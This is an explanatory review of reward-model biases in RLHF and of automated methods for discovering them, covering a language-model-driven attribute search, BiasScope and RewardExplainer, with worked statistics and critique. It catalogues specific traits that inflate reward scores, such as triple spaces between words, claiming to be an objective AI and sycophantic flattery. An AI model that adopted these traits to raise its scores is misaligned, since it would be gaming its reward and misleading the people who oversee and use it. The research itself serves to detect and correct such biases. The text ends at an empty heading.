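# Automated discovery of unanticipated reward model biases and its use in testing debiasing methods

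## Reward model biases and why lists of known ones run short

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number meant to estimate how good people would find the response. Companies and researchers use these numbers to train chatbots on tasks that have no checkable right answer, such as giving advice or summarising an article. Some of the errors in these estimates are systematic. For example, a reward model may score long responses above short ones with the same content, and a chatbot trained on those scores may learn to ramble. A bias is a consistent preference of this kind for something that does not make the response better.

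Researchers have documented a handful of such biases, such as favoring long or flattering responses. They have also proposed many debiasing methods, which change the data, the training or the scoring so that the reward model ignores a trait it shouldn't reward. They usually test a method on the biases it was designed to remove, so it remains unclear how many other biases exist and how the method affects them. Several groups have therefore begun to build automated discovery tools, which look for biases without starting from a list.

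### How a reward model learns and what it steers

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they generate new responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and train the language model to favor responses that score well.

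The training data for the second step are pairs. Each pair holds two responses to one prompt x, a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and the labels usually come from human annotators, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In the standard recipe the reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out one number r(x, y) at the end of the response. To connect the numbers with the labels, developers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

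$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the winner beats the loser. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If both responses score the same, the formula gives the winner a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores two points higher, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the winner scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the model strongly toward reversing the order.

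The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response to that prompt changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. The loss also doesn't include the annotators' reasons for preferring a response. If the longer response wins more often than not in the training data, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher, even if the annotators preferred them for other reasons. More data of the same kind won't necessarily fix this, because many different reward functions fit the same set of preferences, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

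In the third step the language model under training goes by the name of policy, written π. Developers want a high reward, but they also want the policy to stay near the model they started from, π_ref, so they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

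$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential makes small biases matter. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reward model gives one undeserved point to responses with a certain trait. Between two otherwise equal responses, the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of the one with the trait by e², or about 7.4. Best-of-N selection is a simpler use of a reward model that involves no training. The policy writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score, so an undeserved point can decide which response the user sees.

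A large language model (LLM) judge also evaluates responses, but it is a general-purpose model prompted to pick the better of two responses or to grade one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference formally. A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a real number, while a pairwise judge takes a prompt and two responses and returns a verdict. The verdict doesn't indicate how much better the preferred response is. LLM judges often stand in for human annotators, and they have biases of their own.

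### Putting a number on a bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give definitions that make a bias something one can compute. An attribute is a feature of a response that one can describe in words, such as "contains a bulleted list", together with a test that decides whether a given text has it. A counterfactual pair consists of two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that attribute. The bias strength of a reward model towards attribute A is the average change in reward when A is present:

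$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

The average is over prompts and the pairs for each prompt. For a judge, the corresponding measure J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, with a tie counting as half. Attribute A is a bias of the reward model when R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below one half, meaning that the reward model on average scores responses higher with A, while the judge tends to prefer them without it.

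Take an invented attribute, "opens by repeating the user's question", and four counterfactual pairs.

| Prompt | Reward with A | Reward without A | Difference | Judge prefers | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 3.1 | 2.4 | +0.7 | without A | 0 |
| What is a leap year? | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | without A | 0 |
| How do I reset my router? | 4.0 | 2.9 | +1.1 | tie | 0.5 |
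| Which of these two leases is safer? | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | with A | 1 |

The four differences add up to 2.0, so R(A) is 0.5. The judge's four scores add up to 1.5, so J(A) is 0.375. By the definition, repeating the question is a bias of this reward model. If the judge had preferred the repetition in three of the four pairs, J(A) would have been 0.75, and the same R(A) would have counted as a preference shared by the two models.

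Four pairs are weak evidence. The differences vary so much that a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08, and Wang and colleagues accept an attribute only when both measures pass a stricter test. J(A) is a proportion and means the same everywhere, but R(A) is in the units of one particular reward model, so a strength of 0.5 may be large in one model and trivial in another.

Testing for a bias requires pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute being tested. Researchers don't simply compare natural responses, because those with lists, for example, also tend to be longer, and either trait could explain a higher reward. Instead, they have a language model, called a rewriter, add the attribute to an existing response or remove it, and leave the rest alone. But the rewriter may make other changes. When it adds a list, it may also smooth a clumsy sentence, and that change may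 raise the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, first adding the attribute and then removing it, and compare the two rewrites, so that both include the rewriter's incidental changes. Wang and colleagues instead ask for minimal edits and use rewriters from three companies, reasoning that a preference that appears with all three is probably for the attribute. They concede that neither precaution guarantees a pair that differs only in the attribute.

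### Testing for biases with a name

The obvious way to use counterfactual pairs is to list the attributes one worries about and test each. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* with fifteen attributes: avoidance of answering, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. They took some from earlier studies and got others by asking language models.

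The method starts from a comparison in which the reward model has chosen one response and rejected another. GPT-4o identifies the words relevant to an attribute, then rewrites the chosen response to be worse on that attribute or the rejected response to be better. A rewrite that reverses the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons that its rewrites reverse. Together, the rates for the fifteen attributes show how much each one affects the reward model's preferences.

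The profiles of three small open reward models made sense. One had been trained on a dataset about harmful requests, and on that dataset it stood out for its sensitivity to harmlessness, neutrality and avoiding an answer. Individual cases were less reassuring. For a question about betting on dog fights, the same model scored a good refusal higher when the rewriter made it disrespectful to the user or added false information. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger models also tended to score disrespectful rewrites higher.

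A flip rate does not by itself say that anything is wrong. A reward model ought to change its mind when an answer becomes incorrect, so a high rate for correctness is good news and a high rate for verbosity probably is not. Somebody has to supply the standard, and Bharadwaj and colleagues got theirs from people. They studied five traits common in machine-written text: length, structure (chiefly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each trait they built 100 counterfactual pairs and collected three human judgements per pair. They then computed two figures over the N pairs:

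$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

m_i is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the trait, and h_i is 1 if most of the human judges do. Skew is how often the model prefers that version, and miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. In the invented example above, the reward model's skew is 75%. If we treated the judge's verdicts as human majority votes and counted the tie as no preference for A, human skew would be 25% and miscalibration 50%.

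Across the five traits, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both vagueness and jargon. The models' strongest preference in the study was for structure, at 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred the structured version about as often, and miscalibration was lower for structure than for any other trait. Ranking the traits by the models' preferences alone, without the human comparison, would therefore have put the least troubling one first.

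The three LLM judges in the study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with them about which pairs it should win. An LLM judge biased toward sycophancy is poorly suited to evaluating a reward model that may share that bias.

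The training data partly explains these biases. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon the figure was 54.4%. These preferences are mild, but on the counterfactual pairs the five traits correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's, which suggests that training turned mild preferences into strong ones. The human labels are somewhat noisy. Weighted agreement among annotators ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness, and the researchers did the vagueness annotations themselves.

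### What a list leaves out

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce these biases by fine-tuning the reward models on additional training pairs in which the rejected response has the unwanted trait. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose slightly on structure and sycophancy, though within the margin of error. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward model accuracy, barely changed.

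This result has two possible explanations. The extra training may have taught the reward models to attend to substance, in which case they should also resist being swayed by traits that nobody listed. Or it may have taught them only to penalize a few specific patterns. The test can't distinguish between them because GPT-4o wrote both the new training examples and the test pairs, largely from the same rewriting instructions. More generally, a method trained and tested only on listed biases may not work on others.

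More recent work also starts from known biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style biases, including length and paragraph count, because earlier studies or its own experiments had shown models exploiting them. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that adjusts the final layer of a reward model and automatically selects which biases to correct for each dataset. It can only choose from seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

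The tests in that paper overlap heavily with the list of known biases. One consists of 1,000 pairs in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and at least as heavily formatted. The method raised average accuracy on it by 18.0 points. Another test, JudgeBiasBench, also covers biases that are not on the list, such as appeals to authority, sentiment and concreteness. The method raised the average across its seven subsets by 6.9 points, but that average mixes listed and unlisted biases, so it is weak evidence about the unlisted ones.

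Lists hold the biases that people have met in practice, and they let everybody compare methods on the same biases. But fixing a listed bias can make an unlisted one worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the strongest penalty, responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments) on average, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A test that measured only length would have missed both. This result comes from one set-up with one small model, but the same researchers also reviewed 30 published works on debiasing and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere or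 overcorrecting.

There is also no reason to think the lists are nearly complete. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that known biases persist in leading reward models. They also found two new ones, a sensitivity to the order of answers and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model often gives higher scores to text with extra spaces between the words, a bias that a person would be unlikely to think of listing.

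Discovery tools look for unanticipated biases in three main ways. Wang and colleagues have a language model propose attributes and then test them on counterfactual pairs, because this needs no access to the reward model's internals and doesn't restrict in advance what they can find. A second group of researchers reads the reward model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites this activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Liu and colleagues, describing earlier work of this kind, say its appeal is that people can interpret the features and so see what drives a score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide a search for responses it misjudges, arguing that it can be used to expose its own failures without hand-picked attributes or large-scale relabelling.

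## Letting a language model propose biases and test them

Wang and colleagues published a search method in February 2026 and later presented it at the machine learning conference ICML. The method needs only scores from a reward model. A language model reads scored responses and proposes attributes that the reward model may overrate. The method then tests these attributes on counterfactual pairs and uses the most promising ones as starting points for another round of proposals.

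Because the search uses only inputs and outputs, it would also work on a reward model that a company offers as a service without giving access to its internals. Wang and colleagues point out that the search can compare any two models, whether reward models or judges, to find attributes that one favors and the other penalizes. Neither has to be the better model. They also tried looking for biases inside the reward model with sparse autoencoders. Their first experiments turned up less, but they still think the approach deserves study.

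The search is also useful because it returns short descriptions, such as "Triple spaces between words", that can each apply to many responses. A developer can test a description on new prompts, ask people whether they mind the attribute, or write training pairs that discourage it. A single overrated response is harder to use because any of its many features may have raised its score.

A search in natural language can also cover more attributes than a fixed set of measurements, since a rewriter and a judge can work with almost any description. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search through preference data, with no reward model involved, that relies on formal tests such as length thresholds and counts of list items. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six kinds of task, this search recovered known signals of length, formatting and apologetic refusals without a list of biases to look for. But on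 the tasks about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidates was significant. This result doesn't show whether those data contain no such signal or the tests couldn't express it.

### From scored responses to candidate attributes

Wang and colleagues wrote short summaries of 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, medical advice, workplace emails, dream interpretation, and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory. They generated a set of user prompts from each summary and searched each topic separately, so that an attribute could qualify even if it mattered in only one kind of conversation.

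They then sampled responses to the prompts from six open models, ranging from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 72 billion, and scored the responses with the reward model. They used a mix of models so that the responses would differ enough to give a language model something to compare.

Next, a language model reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and describes how they differ. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores by subtracting each from the highest in its group, so rewards of 6, 4 and 1 become scores of 0, 2 and 5. They ask for specific, generalisable features that appear more often in the low-scoring responses, and they don't tell the model that it is looking for biases. The responses with the highest rewards now seem to have done badly, so the language model looks for faults in them. If it were asked what high-scoring responses have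 in common, it would probably name virtues such as clarity and accuracy, which the reward model ought to favor.

A plausible proposal may still be wrong about the reward model. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read pairs of responses and propose why one had earned a higher reward. They then added each proposed behavior to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits moved the reward in the predicted direction for only 35 to 38% of the proposals across the three reward models they examined. A newer model than GPT-4o may guess better, but the result shows why a search needs to test its proposals.

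Wang and colleagues group similar proposals and keep 64 for each topic. A rewriter then adds each attribute to sampled responses, with instructions not to correct mistakes or remove harmful content unless the attribute requires it. The original response serves as the version without the attribute, which avoids a second rewrite. This works as long as few of the original responses already have the attribute.

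In principle, one could skip the rewriting and compare natural responses that have the attribute with natural responses that lack it. Wang and colleagues formally define bias along these lines but don't use the definition, because some attributes are so rare that finding a few examples would require sampling a huge number of responses.

### Selection and mutation

In the first round, the search tests each attribute on 16 prompts from its topic. It uses the reward model first and drops the attributes with the lowest bias strength, up to 40% of them, but keeps any that raise the average reward. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then evaluates the rest. The search drops the attributes that the judge favors most, up to 30%, but keeps any that the judge rejects more than half the time. Using the reward model first saves money, because calls to the judge are the main expense.

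The search now has two numbers for each surviving attribute, and they may rank the attributes differently. One attribute may raise the reward a lot but be only slightly disfavored by the judge, while another raises the reward less but is almost always rejected. The three attributes that the search eventually returned for political questions are an example. These are their scores on the final test, averaged over three rewriters.

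| Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Says what would change its view | +2.26 | 45% |
| Opens by calling itself an objective AI | +1.27 | 39% |
| Puts triple spaces between words | +1.16 | 2% |

An ideal find would have a high first number and a low second one. Ranking by reward alone would put the triple spaces last, and ranking by the judge alone would put them first. Pareto selection avoids having to weigh reward against the judge's disapproval. One attribute beats another only if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one. No attribute in the table beats another in this way, so all three would survive. For conspiracy theories, by contrast, suggesting a mental health professional (+2.82 and 21%) beats encouraging the user to gather evidence (+1.21 and 33%) on both numbers.

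The attributes that no other attribute beats form the Pareto frontier. If there are too few of them to fill the next round, the search keeps them, finds the frontier of the remaining attributes, and repeats this until it has 16. If a frontier has more attributes than the search needs, it takes the ones that raise the reward most.

A language model then writes four variations of each of the 16 attributes, given that attribute's history in the search and the other remaining attributes. The originals stay in the pool, so each variation has to compete with the attribute it came from. The search removes near-duplicates and tests the rest on a new batch of 32 prompts, which makes an attribute less likely to survive because of one lucky batch.

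For each topic, the search starts with 64 attributes and runs four rounds of mutation, each of which adds at most 64 more. It then selects ten from the resulting pool of up to 320.

### Seventeen candidates, ten confirmed

The search tries so many attributes that a few will look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore had three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) make the edits, removed some attributes by hand, and tested the remaining ones on prompts that the search hadn't used. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues examined it in March 2026.

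Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached the final test, each with roughly 250 pairs per rewriter. The rise in reward and the judge's disapproval each had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, in case one rewriter had made a mistake. For each effect, Wang and colleagues take the second smallest of the three p-values and double it, the standard adjustment for requiring two results out of three. They then multiply by 17, a Bonferroni correction, because running 17 tests gives 17 chances of a lucky result. The corrected p-value must be below 0.01.

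Ten of the candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table gives the three rewriters' results in the same order throughout.

| Topic | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| AI consciousness | Explains technical or abstract terms in brackets | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% |
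| AI consciousness | Claims to learn continuously from interactions | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
| Political opinions | Opens by calling itself an objective AI | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 36%, 41%, 40% |
| Political opinions | Puts triple spaces between words | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Says that the user's vigilance shows responsible skepticism | +0.24, +1.05, +0.39 | 22%, 36%, 9% |
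| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% |
| Unethical behavior | Adds a checklist for reporting the behavior | +2.07, +1.77, +0.58 | 12%, 33%, 16% |
| Unethical behavior | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |

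The requirement of two rewriters ruled out the attribute with the largest single score in the study, one of the seven failures. When users asked for TikTok ideas, using long bullets instead of short, punchy lines raised the reward by 6.37 points with one rewriter, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. The average, 2.54, would have made this the second strongest bias of the 17. But the second smallest p-value was about 0.0026, which became 0.088 after doubling and multiplying by 17, well above the threshold. The rewriters had also found this attribute unusually hard to add.

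Three other candidates failed only because the judge didn't clearly disfavor them. For example, ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge preferred responses with and without the phrase about equally often. The reward model clearly favors the phrase, but this doesn't count as a bias under the definition used.

Two of the ten confirmed attributes have weaker evidence than passing the test suggests. The test checks the reward and the judge's verdict separately, so the rewriters that supply the evidence for one need not be those that supply it for the other. For encouraging the user to gather evidence, the first two rewriters produced the rise in reward, while the first and third produced the judge's disapproval. The reward model and the judge both leaned towards the attribute with the second rewriter and against it with the third,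 so only the first rewriter's pairs showed the two models clearly disagreeing. The same is true of describing the mistakes that get people caught. For each of the other eight attributes, the pairs from at least two rewriters point towards both a higher reward and the judge's disapproval.

Some of the ten may also be versions of one broader preference. Wang and colleagues warn that a description can be a special case of a more general bias, and the pairs they published give the warning some support. In one, a user asks for confirmation that Tupac Shakur is hiding in Cuba. The original response refuses in one sentence and then offers other help. The rewriter inserts a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional between the refusal and the offer. In another, a user wants to sneak into a cinema, and the rewriter adds a remark after the refusal about people who act nervous near the ticket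 taker.

Wang and colleagues show three randomly chosen pairs for each of five attributes. For three of these attributes (uncited quotations, mental health advice and mistakes that get people caught), eight of the nine original responses decline to answer or say that they can't verify something. The reward model may give bare refusals low scores and raise the score when almost any relevant sentence is added. It may also be responding to length, since one added sentence can triple the length of a refusal, even though the rewriter is told to keep the length about the same. A developer who treated these attributes as three separate faults might then fix the same fault three times or miss the general one. Comparing each edit with a different addition of the same length to the same refusal would help tell these explanations apart.

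### Triple spaces between words

Extra spacing is the clearest case among the ten. The score rose by at least one point with all three rewriters, and the judge preferred the normally spaced version in 98% of pairs. The edit changes no words, so the effect can't come from a better argument or an added fact.

The triple-space attribute also shows what mutation contributes. Wang and colleagues found triple spaces in none of the sampled responses, so the model that made the first proposals could hardly have picked up the attribute by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring responses. More plausibly, the search started with a related attribute and varied it over several rounds, keeping the variations that scored well.

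Wang and colleagues then tested the same attribute on all 20 topics and found that whether it raised or lowered the reward depended on the topic. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, 2.31 for questions about AI consciousness and 1.09 for medical advice, but lowered it by 1.42 points for math problems, 2.20 for Python debugging and 3.68 for workplace emails. The effect was positive in 13 topics and negative in seven, though two of the positive effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

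The 20 results average about +0.07. A developer who tested triple spaces on an even mixture of these topics would have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the reward model's scores, when it affects them a good deal, in opposite directions depending on the topic. It makes some sense that stray spaces would lower the score of a response containing Python code, where spacing can change what a program does. It is much less obvious why they lower an email's score by 3.68 points and raise the score of an answer about a conspiracy theory by 2.37.

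This supports searching each topic separately. It also limits what one can say about the other confirmed attributes, because the strength of a bias depends on both the reward model and the set of prompts. For example, this model prefers triple spaces on political questions but not on emails. If the reward model's developers had responded by penalising extra spaces everywhere, they would have added a penalty in seven topics where the model already had one.

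### Whether more rounds find more

Mutation makes the search more complicated, so Wang and colleagues compared it with simpler versions. All versions tried 320 attributes per topic. The deepest, described above, had five rounds and four variations per attribute, and a second had three rounds and eight variations per attribute. The flat version had a single round. It also started from 64 proposals, but a language model wrote four variations of each before any were tested, so the scores couldn't guide the variations.

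The comparison is reasonably fair in terms of computation. The flat search tests 320 attributes on 32 prompts each, so the reward model evaluates 10,240 combinations. The deepest search requires at most 11,264, because it retests the attributes that survive each round.

Counting the biases that each version found would reward a search for returning the same idea in ten wordings. Wang and colleagues therefore devised a score that they call diversity-adjusted bias strength. They discard attributes that the judge likes too much, sort the rest from the largest R(A) to the smallest, and turn each description into a vector e of length one, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The score is

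$$\mathrm{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big)$$

The term in angle brackets measures how similar two descriptions are and is close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. The strongest attribute counts in full, and each weaker one counts for less the more it resembles a stronger one. Suppose a search finds two attributes with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5. If their similarity is 0.9, the second adds only 0.15, for a total of 2.15. If their similarity is 0.2, the second adds 1.2, for a total of 3.2.

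On this score, and on plots of the two bias measures, the deepest search did best, the three-round search came second and the flat search came last. But Wang and colleagues had the resources to run each version only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced any attributes that passed the filters. They describe the trend as roughly consistent across topics and say that firm conclusions would need more runs. They nevertheless write in their ICML abstract that iteration "outperforms" the flat search. In their abstract for ICLR, another conference, they write only that it "provides benefits", which fits the evidence better.

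The six topics don't include political opinions, where the search had found the triple spaces. The main results came from the same settings as the deepest search in this comparison, so a repeat of the search apparently either missed the triple spaces, its most striking find, or returned them in a form that didn't pass. Because results seem to vary this much between runs, a developer auditing a reward model would do well to run the search several times and pool the results.

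### Limits and later work

Because the judge was expensive to run, Wang and colleagues restricted their experiments to one family of reward models, Skywork-V2. They expect such audits to become cheaper quickly, and to improve as better language models become available. They leave open whether the search works equally well on other families, or on generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a score.

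The prompts are another limitation. They come from 20 handwritten summaries, and real users ask about other things in other proportions. The effect of triple spaces changes sign from one topic to the next, so the measured strength of a bias could be quite different on the prompts a company uses in training.

The search found no candidates in thirteen topics, including medical advice, emotional support and math. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that there are biases they haven't found, although a separate experiment with planted biases suggests that the search would rarely miss an obvious and widespread one. The triple spaces support the view that the search missed some biases. They raised the reward by more than a point in medical advice too, but the search of that topic didn't find them.

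As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the 17 candidates. Fein and colleagues studied the same Skywork model and four others, two of which share its training procedure but start from different language models. But they looked for other biases and worked mainly with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also suggest an agent version that would give the auditing model more freedom to act, but no one seems to have built it.

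The closest successor is the work of He and colleagues, who replaced the repeated search with a language model trained to predict which behaviors a particular reward model rewards. They examined three other reward models, including a small model related to the Skywork model, and proposed six candidate biases for one of the three, RM-Mistral-7B.

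## Learning biases from a judge's mistakes and from reward changes

In the search by Wang and colleagues, an outside language model compares scored responses and proposes what the reward model might overrate. Two other discovery tools rely more directly on the behavior of the model being studied. BiasScope collects an LLM judge's mistakes and its stated reasons for them, then uses a stronger model to name the biases responsible. RewardExplainer trains a language model to explain why one response earned a higher reward than another. The training favors explanations supported by how the reward changes when responses are edited.

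### From wrong verdicts to named biases

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in LLM judges, which can explain their verdicts in words. An ordinary reward model returns only a number, so the method would need changes to work on one.

The search starts from a library of seven known biases. A judge may favor an answer for its length, position, appeals to authority, or positive or negative tone, for the name of a famous language model, or for a label that presents it as a polished revision. It may also overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is correct.

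A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, uses this library to induce mistakes in the judge. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The teacher rewrites each worse response to display one bias, picked at random from the library, and is instructed to keep the final answer the same. The judge then compares the better response with the rewritten one and explains its choice. The search keeps only the cases that the judge gets wrong.

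Next, the judge receives its own faulty reasoning and has to explain its choice in more detail. Lai and colleagues expect a judge that defends a mistake to make further mistakes, which reveal more about its biases. This step raised the number of confirmed biases from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another, a small gain that could vary from run to run. The teacher then reads the question, both answers and the judge's explanations, and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the error. If so, it names and defines the bias. It also compares each new bias with those in the library and merges near-duplicates.

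Each remaining candidate faces a test on JudgeBench, a separate set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. The teacher rewrites all the wrong answers to display the candidate bias, and the judge evaluates the pairs again. The search confirms bias b if

$$\mathrm{Err}(D_b) > \mathrm{Err}(D)$$

where Err is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong answer, D is the original set and D_b is the rewritten one. Confirmed biases join the library, so the teacher can use them to provoke new kinds of mistakes in the next round. The search stops after four rounds, or sooner if it confirms nothing new.

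Using questions with known answers has an advantage over relying on a second model's opinion, as Wang and colleagues do, to decide that an attribute doesn't deserve a higher reward. On JudgeBench, a judge that switches to the wrong answer has made a mistake, whatever anyone thinks of the attribute. Lai and colleagues take this criterion from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues 12 biases of LLM judges and introduces an automated way to measure them.

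### Counts that depend on a lenient test

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven open models because commercial ones would have cost too much. The table's last two columns show averages over all the biases the search confirmed for each judge.

| Judge | Biases confirmed | Errors on original pairs | Errors with a bias added | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
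| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |

The rise averaged 6.9 points across the seven judges. It was largest for math questions, at 11.1 points, and Lai and colleagues suggest that biases do more harm when a task is easy. But the judges made the fewest errors on math to begin with, so they had more correct verdicts that could become wrong.

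Among the three Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones had fewer confirmed biases. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are more stable. They may be right, but a proposed bias can also pass the test by luck more easily when the judge is weak. The smallest model's error rate of 48.6% is close to guessing, so almost any rewrite could change many of its verdicts in both directions.

A bias passes the test if it raises the error rate at all, and Lai and colleagues report no significance tests. One of the biases they confirmed for Qwen3-8B is "moral licensing", the idea that an ethical caveat can make harmful advice seem acceptable. It raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. But the error rate on the unmodified pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, and moral licensing would have failed against the third round's baseline.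 Wang and colleagues used a much stricter final test, which helps explain why they ended up with ten biases and Lai and colleagues with as many as 48 for a single judge.

The reported rises were also measured on the same JudgeBench pairs used to select the biases. In the selection test, Qwen3-8B's 14 biases have an average error rate of 42.7%, the same figure as in the table. Because selection favors candidates that happened to do well on these pairs, the average would probably be lower on new pairs.

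Suppose a rewrite changes the verdict in 20% of the pairs but is equally likely to change it in either direction. By a rough calculation, chance would then typically move the error rate by about 1.8 points. About half of these candidates with no real effect would pass, with an average rise of about 1.4 points. Luck alone therefore probably can't explain a rise of 6.9 points, though it could explain part of it and some of the weaker biases. Selecting biases on one half of JudgeBench and measuring them on the other half would solve the problem.

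Rewriting may also help wrong answers in ways unrelated to the bias, because the teacher is always told to make the new version clear, logical and persuasive. Lai and colleagues checked that added length and accidentally corrected answers don't explain the whole rise. But they didn't test a version in which the teacher polishes the answer without adding a bias, so general polish may account for part of the effect of every bias they found.

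For most judges, the number of biases found levelled off over the four rounds. Qwen3-8B gained nine biases in the first round, four in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that the search was running out of biases to find. The merging step also contributes to the levelling off, because each new candidate has to differ from everything in a growing library.

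The plateau also depends on the data. Lai and colleagues ran a single round on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of RM-Bench, a set of about 9,000 pairs. From the smallest portion to the largest, the number of biases found rose from 12 to 27 for Mistral-7B, from 11 to 21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14 to 22 for Qwen2.5-7B. More prompts give a judge more ways to make mistakes. A search that levels off on RewardBench may have little left to find there, but other prompts could still reveal more biases.

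### What the names describe

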